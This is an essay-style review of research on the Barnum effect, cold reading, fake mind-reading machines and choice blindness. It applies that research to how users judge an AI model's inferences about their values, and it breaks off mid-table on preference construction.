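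The wording of the question may matter most for anyone evaluating an AI. Several studies found that people rate a Barnum sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. But when Roger Greene asked participants directly whether the sketch described them as a unique person, they still called it accurate but recognised that it would fit their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene later compared Barnum statements with people's real results from a personality inventory and with the reverse of those results. Participants rated the Barnum statements as the most accurate of the three and the least individual.

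People may rate an empty description of themselves as more accurate than a genuine one. Asking them whether the description would also fit most other people can reveal the difference. Yun and colleagues could have asked their participants this about the value graphs.

### Cold reading and the chat window

A Barnum sketch is fixed in advance, but a skilled fortune teller adapts it to the client, which is closer to what an assistant does. Hyman calls this cold reading, in which the fortune teller persuades a stranger that they know all about the stranger's personality and problems. Hyman read palms for money as a teenager, and he describes the technique in enough detail to copy.

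The reader starts with likely guesses. Most clients come about love, money or health, and their age, clothes and speech narrow the options. In a story Hyman takes from the magician John Mulholland, a woman of about thirty arrived wearing expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He also guessed, correctly, that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about accepting so soon. He told her it was all right to marry.

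Next the reader tests the guesses by watching how the client reacts. He mentions a general kind of problem, often as a question, and looks for a change in her eyes or posture. If she responds, he repeats the point as a statement. If she doesn't, he tries something else, and she hardly notices the wrong guess if he phrased it as a question.

The client also supplies much of the meaning. The reader tells her at the start that words are imprecise and that she should translate what he says into terms of her own life, so if a remark doesn't fit, the fault is hers. When one does fit, she later remembers the event it brought to mind and credits the reader with having known about it. Hyman considers this the most important rule.

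Finally, the reader repeats what the client has told him. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked three-quarters of the time. Afterwards she praised the reader's insight and insisted that she had not said a word.

Palm readers can fool themselves in the same way. After a few years, Hyman had come to believe in palmistry because his clients agreed with his readings. Then a professional mentalist suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. He did, and the readings were as successful as ever. This was only a rough measurement of a false approval rate, because he tested few clients and judged the results himself, but it was the right measurement to make.

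Hyman called Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, Doctor, a primitive cold reader. Doctor imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. If a user wrote that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program asked whether he had. It had no means of understanding her. Hyman also describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant was sure that the counsellor had understood the problem.

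A modern example comes from October 2024, when ChatGPT users were asking it to tell them something they might not know about themselves. The software developer Simon Willison tried this when his account's memory held only a few notes, mostly about his programming projects, and described the result in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (Willison, 2024). ChatGPT told him that he blended efficiency with creativity and had a natural ability to make tools that were robust and "unexpectedly resourceful". He compared this with the notes and found that it was based only on his having mentioned some projects.

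A writer for Tom's Guide asked the same question. The answer, according to *ChatGPT can remember some of what you tell it*, was that the writer balanced creativity with structural thinking and combined precision with imagination. Two people who write about technology may share these traits, but neither would have learned from the compliment alone that the other had received nearly the same one.

A model with access to someone's real history can describe that person more specifically, though some critics have argued that a chatbot's apparent understanding of its users is never more than a series of statistically likely sentences that users apply to themselves. Willison himself allowed that a longer and more personal record might produce something better grounded. Seven months later, after ChatGPT had begun to draw on all of a user's past chats, Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s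 new memory dossier*, got it to print its summary of him. Hardly anyone else could accept that summary as a description of themselves, because it recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, watched pelicans, had experimented with prickly pear syrup in cocktails and had calculated the carbon emissions of orchestras.

Users can also see when specific claims are wrong. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes asking ChatGPT for a picture of her based on what it remembered. The picture showed her with a wedding ring, a mistake she could spot without any insight into herself because she was no longer married.

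But almost everything in Willison's summary was a fact or an interest that he himself had revealed. Ruth also told her assistant about the workshop. She did not tell it that she puts independence before security, and that is the claim she needs to check. The accurate details could make it harder to check. Hyman advises readers to produce one fact that the client thinks they could not have known, because the client will then assume that the reader knows everything. Dickson and Kelly also suggest that one or two strikingly accurate statements may lead people to accept the rest. If the assistant mentions the workshop, the name of her daughter's school and her quarrel with her manager, Ruth may also believe a claim about her values that none of those facts supports.

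Willison's remedy is to read the stored notes before asking for the insight, so that the user can separate what she told the model from what it added. This removes the surprise, but she still has to decide whether what it added is true.

Users notice whether a model has information about them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked repeatedly with an AI model about relationships. Those whose model was personalised from memory or from a survey rated it as more personalised than a control group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations respectively. If the ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, someone from the memory group would give a higher rating than someone from the control group about 68 percent of the time. But the study compared having real information with having none, so it doesn't show whether users would have noticed if the information had been somebody else's, or whether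 the model drew the right conclusions from it.

### Choosing one's own description from several

Forer argued that a test deserves confidence only if it gives different predictions for different clients and the clients confirm them. A recognition test applies this standard by having each person read several descriptions, without knowing whose they are, and try to pick their own. If every description is general enough to fit everyone, people can only guess.

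Suppose 100 users each see five descriptions, one written for them and four written for other users. Guessing would give 20 correct picks on average, with a standard error of

√(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.

If 30 of the 100 users pick their own description, that is 2.5 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do as well only about once in 90 attempts. So the descriptions contain something that users can recognise, but apparently not much. If some users recognise their own and the rest guess, about 12 or 13 recognise it, since a fifth of the remaining 87 or 88 would be right by luck. Perhaps 90 of the 100 would have called their description accurate if the researchers had asked, and that number could have been the same if only 20, the number expected by chance, had picked correctly.

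Hyman recounts an early experiment of this kind, which Norman Sundberg published in 1955. Forty-four students took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long, widely used questionnaire, and two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each student from the results. Each student then read their own sketch beside a fake one, and 26 of the 44 chose the fake as the better description. The students did not show that they could tell which sketch was theirs. They may not have preferred the fake either, since guessing would give 22 on average and 26 is only 1.2 standard errors above that. Hyman concluded that asking the client is a completely useless check, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

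The best-known recognition test was part of a study of astrology by the physicist Carlson, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983). Astrologers wrote personality descriptions from people's times and places of birth, and each participant tried to pick their own description from three. Guessing would be right one time in three, and the astrologers who advised on the design predicted that participants would be right at least half the time. Carlson decided in advance to require a difference of 2.5 standard deviations before counting the result for either side. The study appeared in *Nature* as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985).

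Of the 83 participants, 28 picked their own description, almost exactly as many as expected from guessing. Carlson drew no conclusion about the astrologers from this result, because participants had also failed to recognise their own results on the California Psychological Inventory, a standard personality test. People who fail a recognition test may have received a bad description, or may be unable to recognise a good one. Carlson based the negative verdict on astrology on a separate test in which the astrologers had to match birth charts to personality profiles.

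Carlson's design is a useful model because it included a control group. Each control participant had the same sun sign as someone in the main group and read the same three descriptions as that person, none of which was about the control participant. If one description were more appealing, or fitted what people expect of their sun sign, both groups would favour it. Forty-two of the 94 controls picked their counterpart's own description, which is 2.3 standard errors above chance. This was probably luck, since the main group did not favour those descriptions. But if the main group had scored as high and there had been no controls, the result would have looked like modest evidence for astrology.

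The psychologist Suitbert Ertel (2009) later criticised the study in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson’s Renowned Astrology Tests*, published in a journal that specialises in research on anomalies. His defence of the astrologers rests on a marginal result, which he does not regard as proof of astrology, but several of his objections apply to recognition tests in general. He points out that Carlson drew the wrong profiles at random, so the three on offer were sometimes very similar, and one astrologer withdrew for this reason. Ertel would have preferred a choice between two. He also notes that the personality test results were graphs of 18 scores, which are harder to understand than prose.

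The sample was also small, with only 56 people trying to pick their own personality test results. Guessing would give about 19 correct picks, with a standard error of 3.5, so 28 people, half the group, would have had to pick correctly to reach Carlson's threshold. The experiment would probably have missed a moderate ability to recognise oneself.

There is some evidence that people can recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe experiments in which Greene, Harris and Macon showed students their real profile on the California inventory beside its exact opposite. Senior and graduate students reliably chose the real one. Second-year students did not in the first experiment, which included only 17 of them, but did in a second. They were even better at recognising their scores on an aptitude test, so people seem to know their intellectual strengths better than their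 personal characteristics. However, an exact opposite is easier to reject than the plausible mistakes an assistant would make.

In a recognition test of an AI's descriptions, if one of the five mentions a furniture workshop, Ruth will pick it even if it is wrong about her values. Carlson's astrologers had to leave out clues to age, place and time, and an AI's descriptions would similarly have to contain only statements about values. The other four should also be descriptions of office workers with children, so that Ruth cannot identify hers by demographic group alone.

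People who defy expectations are especially useful in such a test, since guesses based on their group will be wrong about them. In their study of how models make up facts about users, Sun and colleagues had a model generate 72 of their invented users, some to fit the stereotype of their occupation and others to contradict it. Tomas, the printer who plays the organ, might look like a typical small businessman who prizes his independence. If he can pick out his own description from those of other shop owners, the AI has probably captured something about him that his occupation would not have suggested.

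The researchers could also have each user rate all five descriptions before choosing. The ratings of the other four would give the false approval rate for descriptions as plausible as the AI's own. A successful pick would still be a self-report, so if Ruth is mistaken about herself, it would have the same weakness as a questionnaire.

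## Experiments with fake mind-reading machines

A Barnum description is true of most people, so someone who accepts one is usually right. To learn how people respond to more specific claims that may be false, researchers have built machines that appear to read a person's mood or attitudes but have no information about either.

### How people tested a random mood meter

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. A gauge on the page moved as they typed, and a caption explained that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge, which the researchers called the E-meter, actually moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters. It didn't move for words like "the" and "of", so it seemed to respond to the meaningful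 ones. A slight bias also made it drift towards positive or negative over the session.

The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called the meter accurate as inaccurate. They were well placed to judge, since they had written the text and lived through the events.

Many participants tested the meter. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm counted family and trust as good things. But a random meter would pass a two-word test like this about one time in four. To detect a random meter, the participant would have had to decide in advance what each word should do, try negative words as well as positive ones, and count the misses. Another participant added a few positive words to the end of a gloomy text and found it "somewhat impressive" that the meter didn't respond, apparently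 because a couple of words shouldn't change a clever algorithm's result.

Other participants made excuses for the machine. One said they had not given it "enough to work with". Another called it somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, but decided in the same answer that it was rather accurate.

Ruth could easily make the same mistake. If she asks her assistant why it thinks she puts independence first, it will mention the workshop, and she may take that as evidence that it understands her values. But if it had told her she puts security first, it would have mentioned her savings.

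The median of 5 is not very reliable, though. Four of the 12 participants were contacts of the researchers, who fixed flaws in the meter after each of those four had tried it. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Springer and colleagues say the sample is far too small for an accurate estimate. Luck may also explain some of the high ratings. The meter could drift in only two directions, so for people whose writing had a clear tone, it would have ended up on the correct side about half the time. People who saw that happen had some reason to call it accurate.

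A later experiment suggests that such matches matter a great deal when people judge a machine's accuracy. For *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a working mood meter using 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. The meter accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in mood. Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience, then reported how positive they thought their writing was and how positive the meter had judged it to be. Among the 23 who saw only the gauge, those who reported a larger gap between the two tended to rate the meter as less accurate. The correlation was −0.90, so the gap accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in accuracy ratings.

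These users were selective, but their ratings reflected little more than the opinions they already held. That is harmless when they are judging whether a paragraph they wrote sounds sad, because the writer's opinion is probably right. But if Ruth is wrong about which of her values comes first, a rating formed this way will repeat her error.

The other 18 people also saw each word highlighted in a colour that showed how it had moved the meter. For them the correlation was only −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a group. Springer and Whittaker's regression equation gives these predicted accuracy ratings:

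| | Gauge only | Gauge with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Meter agrees with the user | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Meter is three points off | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Users who saw the explanation gave lower ratings to readings they agreed with, because it exposed silly errors, such as counting "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". But the explanation nearly doubled the ratings of readings that were far from the user's own. One user said the meter had got several individual things wrong but had done a good job on the whole. People might also rate an assistant's mistaken inference about their values more highly if it gives reasons. Yun's participant who changed his mind about the importance of a secure country did so after reading the model's reasons, though the model may have been right.

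Seventeen of the 41 said they had changed their writing to influence the meter. This had no detectable effect on how accurate they thought the meter was.

### Trusting the machine over oneself

Three people in the experiment with the random meter wrote as if it could detect their real feelings behind the text. One thought the text should have scored as neutral or slightly negative, but the meter had gone much lower. The participant explained that the text mostly listed minor issues but the week had been emotionally hard, and so treated an apparent error about the text as an accurate reading of their feelings. It is difficult to see what reading would have made this person doubt the meter.

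Users have similarly deferred to a program that did have information about them. Warshaw, Matthews and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, studied KnowMe, a working system that inferred people's personality and values from their social media posts. It used Schwartz's theory of values, grouping them into five broad categories. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the program compared each person's scores with those of the rest of the population and summarised the most distinctive ones in a paragraph. Of the 18 volunteers, 17 agreed that it had captured their personality, including some who rarely posted or used only professional accounts.

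The volunteers found their profiles "creepily accurate" and felt unqualified to change them much, because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. Springer and colleagues, who include one of the KnowMe researchers, add that users hesitated to correct the profile even when they disagreed with it. One user said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

KnowMe's profiles may well have been accurate, since nobody showed the volunteers a false one for comparison. A reporter for Good Times fed the same algorithm some old posts from high school and was impressed by the result. It described someone who enjoys familiar routines and looks for ways to express themselves, a description many people could accept. But the hesitation to correct profiles is a problem whether or not they were right. Some products let users edit the system's inferences about them, and a developer might assume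 that whatever users leave unchanged is correct. If users think the system knows better than they do, they will leave mistakes unchanged too.

After a machine does something impressive, people more readily believe it can do more. In *Empirical neuroenchantment* (Ali, Lifshitz and Raz, 2014), 58 students sat under a salon hair-dryer dome attached to medical scrap from the 1960s, which the experimenters said was a new kind of brain scanner. Each student wrote down a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, and hid the paper in a pocket. After the "scan", the computer displayed all four answers, which an experimenter had obtained by a magician's trick.

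Seventy-six percent of the students believed in the machine. So did about 65 percent of the 26 who were taking an advanced course on brain imaging, even though their professor had repeatedly taught that such mind-reading was impossible and had mentioned that he used to be a stage mind-reader. After the demonstration, the students also thought it more likely that the scanner could work out more complex thoughts.

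Ali and colleagues treat this as a failure of critical thinking, but they acknowledge another interpretation. The students had seen the machine produce the right answers in a university laboratory, and it was sensible to give that some weight. It was more doubtful to infer that a machine that could identify a colour and a country could also read complex thoughts. Hyman's advice to produce one surprising fact relies on people making the same kind of inference.

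### Who believes an invented prediction

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied which people are easiest to convince, a question the experiments with the meter and the scanner left largely open. The 238 online participants each gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played an investment game with 10,000 virtual dollars. The researchers said they would use all of this to predict how the participant would invest in future.

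They then showed each participant three predictions, supposedly from astrology, personality psychology and an AI model. The researchers had written the predictions beforehand and used ChatGPT to vary the wording. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse. Each participant's three predictions had the same verdict and differed mainly in their opening lines, which mentioned the Moon and Saturn, a Myers-Briggs profile, or an AI that analyzes clicks and likes.

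Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The prediction is accurate". The AI's prediction scored 5.10 for validity, a statistical estimate for the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who received the favourable version. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Participants agreed even more strongly that the prediction described them personally (an estimated 5.33 for the same group), although it did not depend on anything they had done.

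Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than favourable ones. For the reference group that means a rating of 3.91, just below the midpoint of the scale, so the researchers' conclusion that people generally found the predictions convincing applies only to the favourable ones. As with flattering Barnum sketches, people may have rated the favourable predictions higher out of vanity or because those predictions were true of more people. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* also reports that people prefer favourable predictions, but it is Lee's master's thesis on the same 238 participants, so it is not independent confirmation.

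People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but participants got the same verdict from all three sources, so anyone who already thought of themselves as a rational investor had a reason to accept all three. A separate questionnaire on paranormal beliefs provides somewhat better evidence of superstition. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points more valid. However, the questionnaire doesn't purely measure superstition, because it includes questions about God and heaven as well as horoscopes and black cats.

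The researchers expected analytic thinkers to find the AI more credible than astrology. They measured analytic thinking with trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place, and with questions about whether people enjoy hard thinking. Analytic thinking had no significant effect on how valid the AI's prediction seemed, though the estimate leaned slightly towards more belief. Familiarity with AI made no clear difference either. These results are not very surprising, because nothing in the text showed that it was invented, so reading it carefully gave no advantage. Participants would have needed to see what the others had received to discover the deception.

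Perceived validity did rise with interest in the subject, by 0.27 points for each extra point of interest in one's own investing on a five-point scale. People who ask an AI what they value are presumably interested in the answer, so the same effect may apply to them.

### When the verdict changes the attitude

A false verdict can also change the attitude it is supposed to describe. Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023), in *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, used stage magic to convince 59 people that a machine could read their likes, mistakes and deepest attitudes from their brains. The machine then reported that each person's brain had a positive or negative attitude towards charity, but the researchers had assigned these verdicts at random.

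In both groups, about 80 percent of participants came up with reasons why the verdict made sense. Their stated attitudes to charity moved towards the verdict, but their donations did not. The change in attitudes resembles choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their recorded choice or opinion.

The gap between attitudes and donations matters when testing an AI. If a researcher shows users what the AI has inferred about them and then checks it with a questionnaire, some users will have moved towards the AI's view before they answer. Even an AI that guessed at random would then agree with the questionnaire more often than chance, because its guesses had changed the answers. Researchers can avoid this by collecting users' own answers first, as Koo and colleagues did when they asked people how their values differed between relationships. They can also compare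 the AI's inferences with what people do.

It is less clear what the gap implies about the participants themselves. They may have changed only what they said, to be consistent with the machine or to please the experimenters, while caring about charity as much as before. In that case their donations are the better guide to what they value. But donations also depend on how much money people have, and with about 30 people in each group the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or larger, so it could have missed a modest effect on giving.

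Suppose the assistant tells Ruth for months that she puts independence first. She starts saying so more firmly herself, but then turns down the lease on a workshop, as she had turned down the partnership. The assistant's claim would match her questionnaire answers but not her conduct.

Experiments on fake AI help with tasks sometimes show a similar split. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI was watching them through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty. Those who believed this rated their own performance higher than people without the supposed AI did, but the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. By contrast, in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), people with a fake AI performed better and responded faster, even when the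 researchers had told them to expect poor results. A warning that an assistant can make mistakes may therefore do little to lower a user's expectations of it.

### Whether people could tell a real machine from a fake one

None of these experiments compared ratings of a fake machine with ratings of an accurate one. They show that people often approve unfounded claims, but not how much more often they would approve well-founded ones.

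The two E-meters can be compared only very roughly, because the two groups had different writing tasks and came from different places, and the working meter was wrong by an average of 16 points out of 100. The random meter had a median rating of 5 ("slightly accurate") and the working one a median of 6 ("accurate"), so people may be able to tell the difference, but not by much. A later experiment with 100 people, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), addressed a different question by having them try the meter with and without the highlighted words.

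To settle the matter, researchers would need a comparison with readings that are invented or belong to someone else. Yun's value graphs also lacked this comparison.

The deception also limits what these experiments can show, because high rates of belief partly reflect how well the researchers staged them. In *The illusory trip*, an interview with The Microdose, Olson explains that magicians combine many subtle layers of deception so that no gap shows. For a study of fake psychedelics, his team used about 11 research assistants, a security guard and people in lab coats. Commercial AI assistants aren't staged by magicians, but the well-known companies behind them and their record of being useful could be just as persuasive.

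The systems are also old or very simple. None of the fake machines could hold a conversation, and the KnowMe study dates from 2015. A current assistant has real information about its users and gets much about them right. Users might catch its errors more easily because its claims are more specific, or miss them because so much else is correct. One recent experiment, *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026), gave 40 people random feedback on their character, supposedly from ChatGPT, from an AI capable of consciousness, or from someone they had just met. But the researchers studied brain responses, and did not ask participants whether the feedback seemed accurate or how they would have described themselves.

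Most of these experiments lasted a single session. People might become better judges over months of use, but that probably depends on whether they find out when the machine was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received factual advice from assistants that varied in helpfulness. When they learned after each conversation whether the advice had been right, they came to rely on some assistants more than others. Without that feedback, repeated exposure did not change how much they relied on them, although on the first trial they had been more easily persuaded of true answers than of false ones. If an assistant tells Ruth that she puts independence before security, she can't look up whether it is right, as she could with a fact, and she may not face a decision that tests the claim for years.

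## Experiments on how well people know their own values

Ruth can check the assistant's description only against what she knows about herself. To judge "independence matters to you", she has to know what she values, but to judge "you turned down the partnership because you wanted a steady wage", she has to know why she turned it down. People can be right about what they value and wrong about why they chose something, so the experiments on the two should be considered separately.

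### Explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. A companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a position effect.

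According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, not by observing the real one, and they are right when the two happen to match. In another of their experiments, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports about their own reactions were no more accurate than other students' guesses.

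A third experiment more closely resembles rating an AI. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version liked him less and found his accent irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected their opinion of the accent, and said that the accent had made them dislike him. Similarly, Ruth may find her assistant's description of her accurate partly because she likes the assistant, while believing that she likes it because the description is accurate.

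Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people mostly failed too. They also acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, or may have been right that something else mattered more. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some related experiments, properly analysed, showed that people did have access to them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to be about.

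That last criticism seems right about values. The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen, and presumably knew that they wanted good stockings, but they didn't know what had made them choose that pair over identical ones. Since the pairs were identical, there was no good reason for them to find.

Nisbett and Wilson describe a long series of experiments that is harder to dismiss, in which Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Participants insisted that the other people had made no difference, however the researchers phrased the question. They were wrong about what had stopped them, though they may well have known that they valued helping.

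### Swapping a choice after someone has made it

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them it influenced, so it cannot prove any one shopper's explanation false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a group based mainly at Lund University in Sweden complained that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. By then, the group had found a way to test individuals by asking them to explain a choice they had not made.

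The original version uses a card trick. The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, each with a copy of the other face hidden behind it, and the participant points to the face they find more attractive. The experimenter turns the photographs face down and slides across the table the copy that was hidden behind the chosen photograph, covering the chosen photograph with a sleeve. The participant picks up the copy, which shows the face they rejected, and explains why they chose it.

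In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces each and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the researchers then secretly swapped the faces and presented the rejected one as the participant's choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent when counting every swap they later claimed to have suspected. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

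Some of the explanations cited features that only the swapped face had, so those features could not have been the reasons for the original choice. A few people instead described the face they had originally chosen, praising the woman's smile when she wasn't smiling in the photograph in front of them. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. This suggests that Ruth's ability to explain fluently why a description fits her is weak evidence that it does.

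Most people have little reason to remember which of two strangers they found prettier, so this experiment doesn't show that they would accept any description of what they care about. The later experiments on moral and political opinions are more relevant.

### Swapped moral and political opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing altered versions underneath. The ratings stayed the same, but two of the statements participants then had to discuss now meant the opposite. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The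 experimenter read the altered opinion back as a question to prevent misunderstanding, and asked for reasons.

Participants either corrected or later claimed to have noticed 47 percent of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions did no better than the rest.

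Half the participants rated general principles instead of current issues. One principle was that it is more important for a society to protect its citizens' personal integrity than to promote their welfare, and the reversed version put welfare first. The assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it told Ruth that she puts independence before security when she does the opposite. Participants accepted about 56 percent of the reversed principles. Even if they had accepted every unaltered one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.8, so agreement would raise the probability that a description had the two values in the right order from 0.5 to 0.64. However, the participants thought they were reading their own answers, and people may be more willing to question an AI's inference.

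*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would accept a false overall picture of their political views. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, participants answered 12 questions on which the two main political blocs disagreed. The experimenter secretly filled in a second form with answers favouring the bloc they opposed, then stuck it over the original. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they were asked to explain. When the experimenter added up the answers with them, 92 percent accepted a total that put them in the wrong bloc.

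Once someone has accepted the separate answers, it is logical to accept their sum. But an assistant also builds its conclusions on smaller inferences, and a user who leaves several of these unchallenged may find it hard to dispute the conclusion.

The participants' voting intentions then moved towards the false total by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group. Ten percent switched from one bloc to the other, and 19 percent went from supporting a bloc to being undecided. About half of those who were not influenced said they had ignored the total because of their ideological identity or their past votes.

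*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), an adaptation in Argentina, found similar blindness to individual swaps. Participants detected 40 percent of them in the street and 45 percent online. However, none of the 56 people in the street who had backed a candidate changed their minds, and the online participants were not significantly more likely to change than a control group. Many explained that they had strong feelings against the other party or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. People may therefore defend a broad allegiance better than the separate opinions meant to support it. If Ruth thinks of herself as a free spirit, she may reject a description that contradicts this, even if it is correct.

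People's opinions can also change. In the first experiment of *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people rated political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of these changes. When they rated the same statements again a few minutes later, 73 percent of their ratings for the accepted changes were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers. After a week, 41 percent still were. For statements whose answers had not been moved, the figure was 11 to 12 percent.

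Those percentages exaggerate the effect of the swaps. People tended to correct swaps of the opinions they were most confident in, so the accepted swaps were more often of weaker opinions. A fairer comparison includes all the swapped statements, whether or not people corrected them, because the researchers chose them at random. Opinions on these statements moved about 13 points further than opinions on the others within minutes, and about 5 points further after a week. The effect may not last a week with faces. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change in preference at first but none a week later.

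Among people who accepted a swap, those who had to give reasons for the false answer changed their views more than those who only read it aloud. An assistant that tells Ruth she puts independence first and then asks her to say more about it could unintentionally make a wrong description more convincing to her. She might not notice the change. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people changed their attitudes after writing an essay against their own views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion.

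### Whether people notice and say nothing

All these detection rates depend on people speaking up. Someone who notices a swap might stay silent because they assume they pressed the wrong key, don't want to embarrass the experimenter, or don't much care.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a screen while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps as they happened. The total rose to 92 percent after the researchers revealed the trick and asked which choices they had swapped. Participants' pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. Most of the ten had still invented reasons for choosing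 those pictures.

The researchers conclude that people usually detect the swaps. The evidence is good for those photographs, but the experiment made detection easier than the earlier ones. It had eight swaps, showed each picture for five seconds before anyone had to speak, and used no sleight of hand. Participants were also choosing the picture they thought other people had rated as more beautiful, which isn't quite the same as choosing their own favourite. Another 23 people, tested with faces, identified only 72 percent of the swaps in total. They could later pick out only 29 percent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time.

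The Lund researchers had anticipated the objection that participants noticed the reversals and accepted them out of politeness. Their survey on morality made it easy for people to say they had misread a question, and those who accepted the reversals seemed genuinely surprised to learn about them. In a later online experiment, Johansson, Hall and Parnamets told participants to look out for false feedback, and some still mistook choices they had not made for their own. The changes in political opinion a week later are also hard to explain if everyone was only being polite.

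Rieznik and colleagues suggest that people can register that an answer is wrong without becoming aware of it. Their online participants were less confident in swapped answers than in real ones, even when they did not ask to change them. However, the program always displayed a swapped answer as a mild opinion, just past the midpoint of the scale, and people may simply be less confident in mild opinions.

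The likeliest explanation is that people miss some swaps and keep quiet about others, in proportions that depend on the experiment. For someone who only sees that Ruth approved a description, it makes no difference which happened, because her approval is misleading either way. It does matter for the remedy. If users notice mistakes and stay silent, a developer can get better answers by making it easy to object, for example by asking "which part of this is least true of you?" If they don't notice, an invitation to object will help much less. (The same problem may affect people who are paid to rate AI answers, and so the models that developers train on their ratings.)

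### Preferences that depend on the question

Some psychologists doubt that people always have a definite order of priorities, though we have so far assumed that Ruth has one, whether or not she can report it. These psychologists think people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the way they are asked affects the result. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the evidence, much of it from experiments with gambles that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the late 1960s.

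They ran one of these experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
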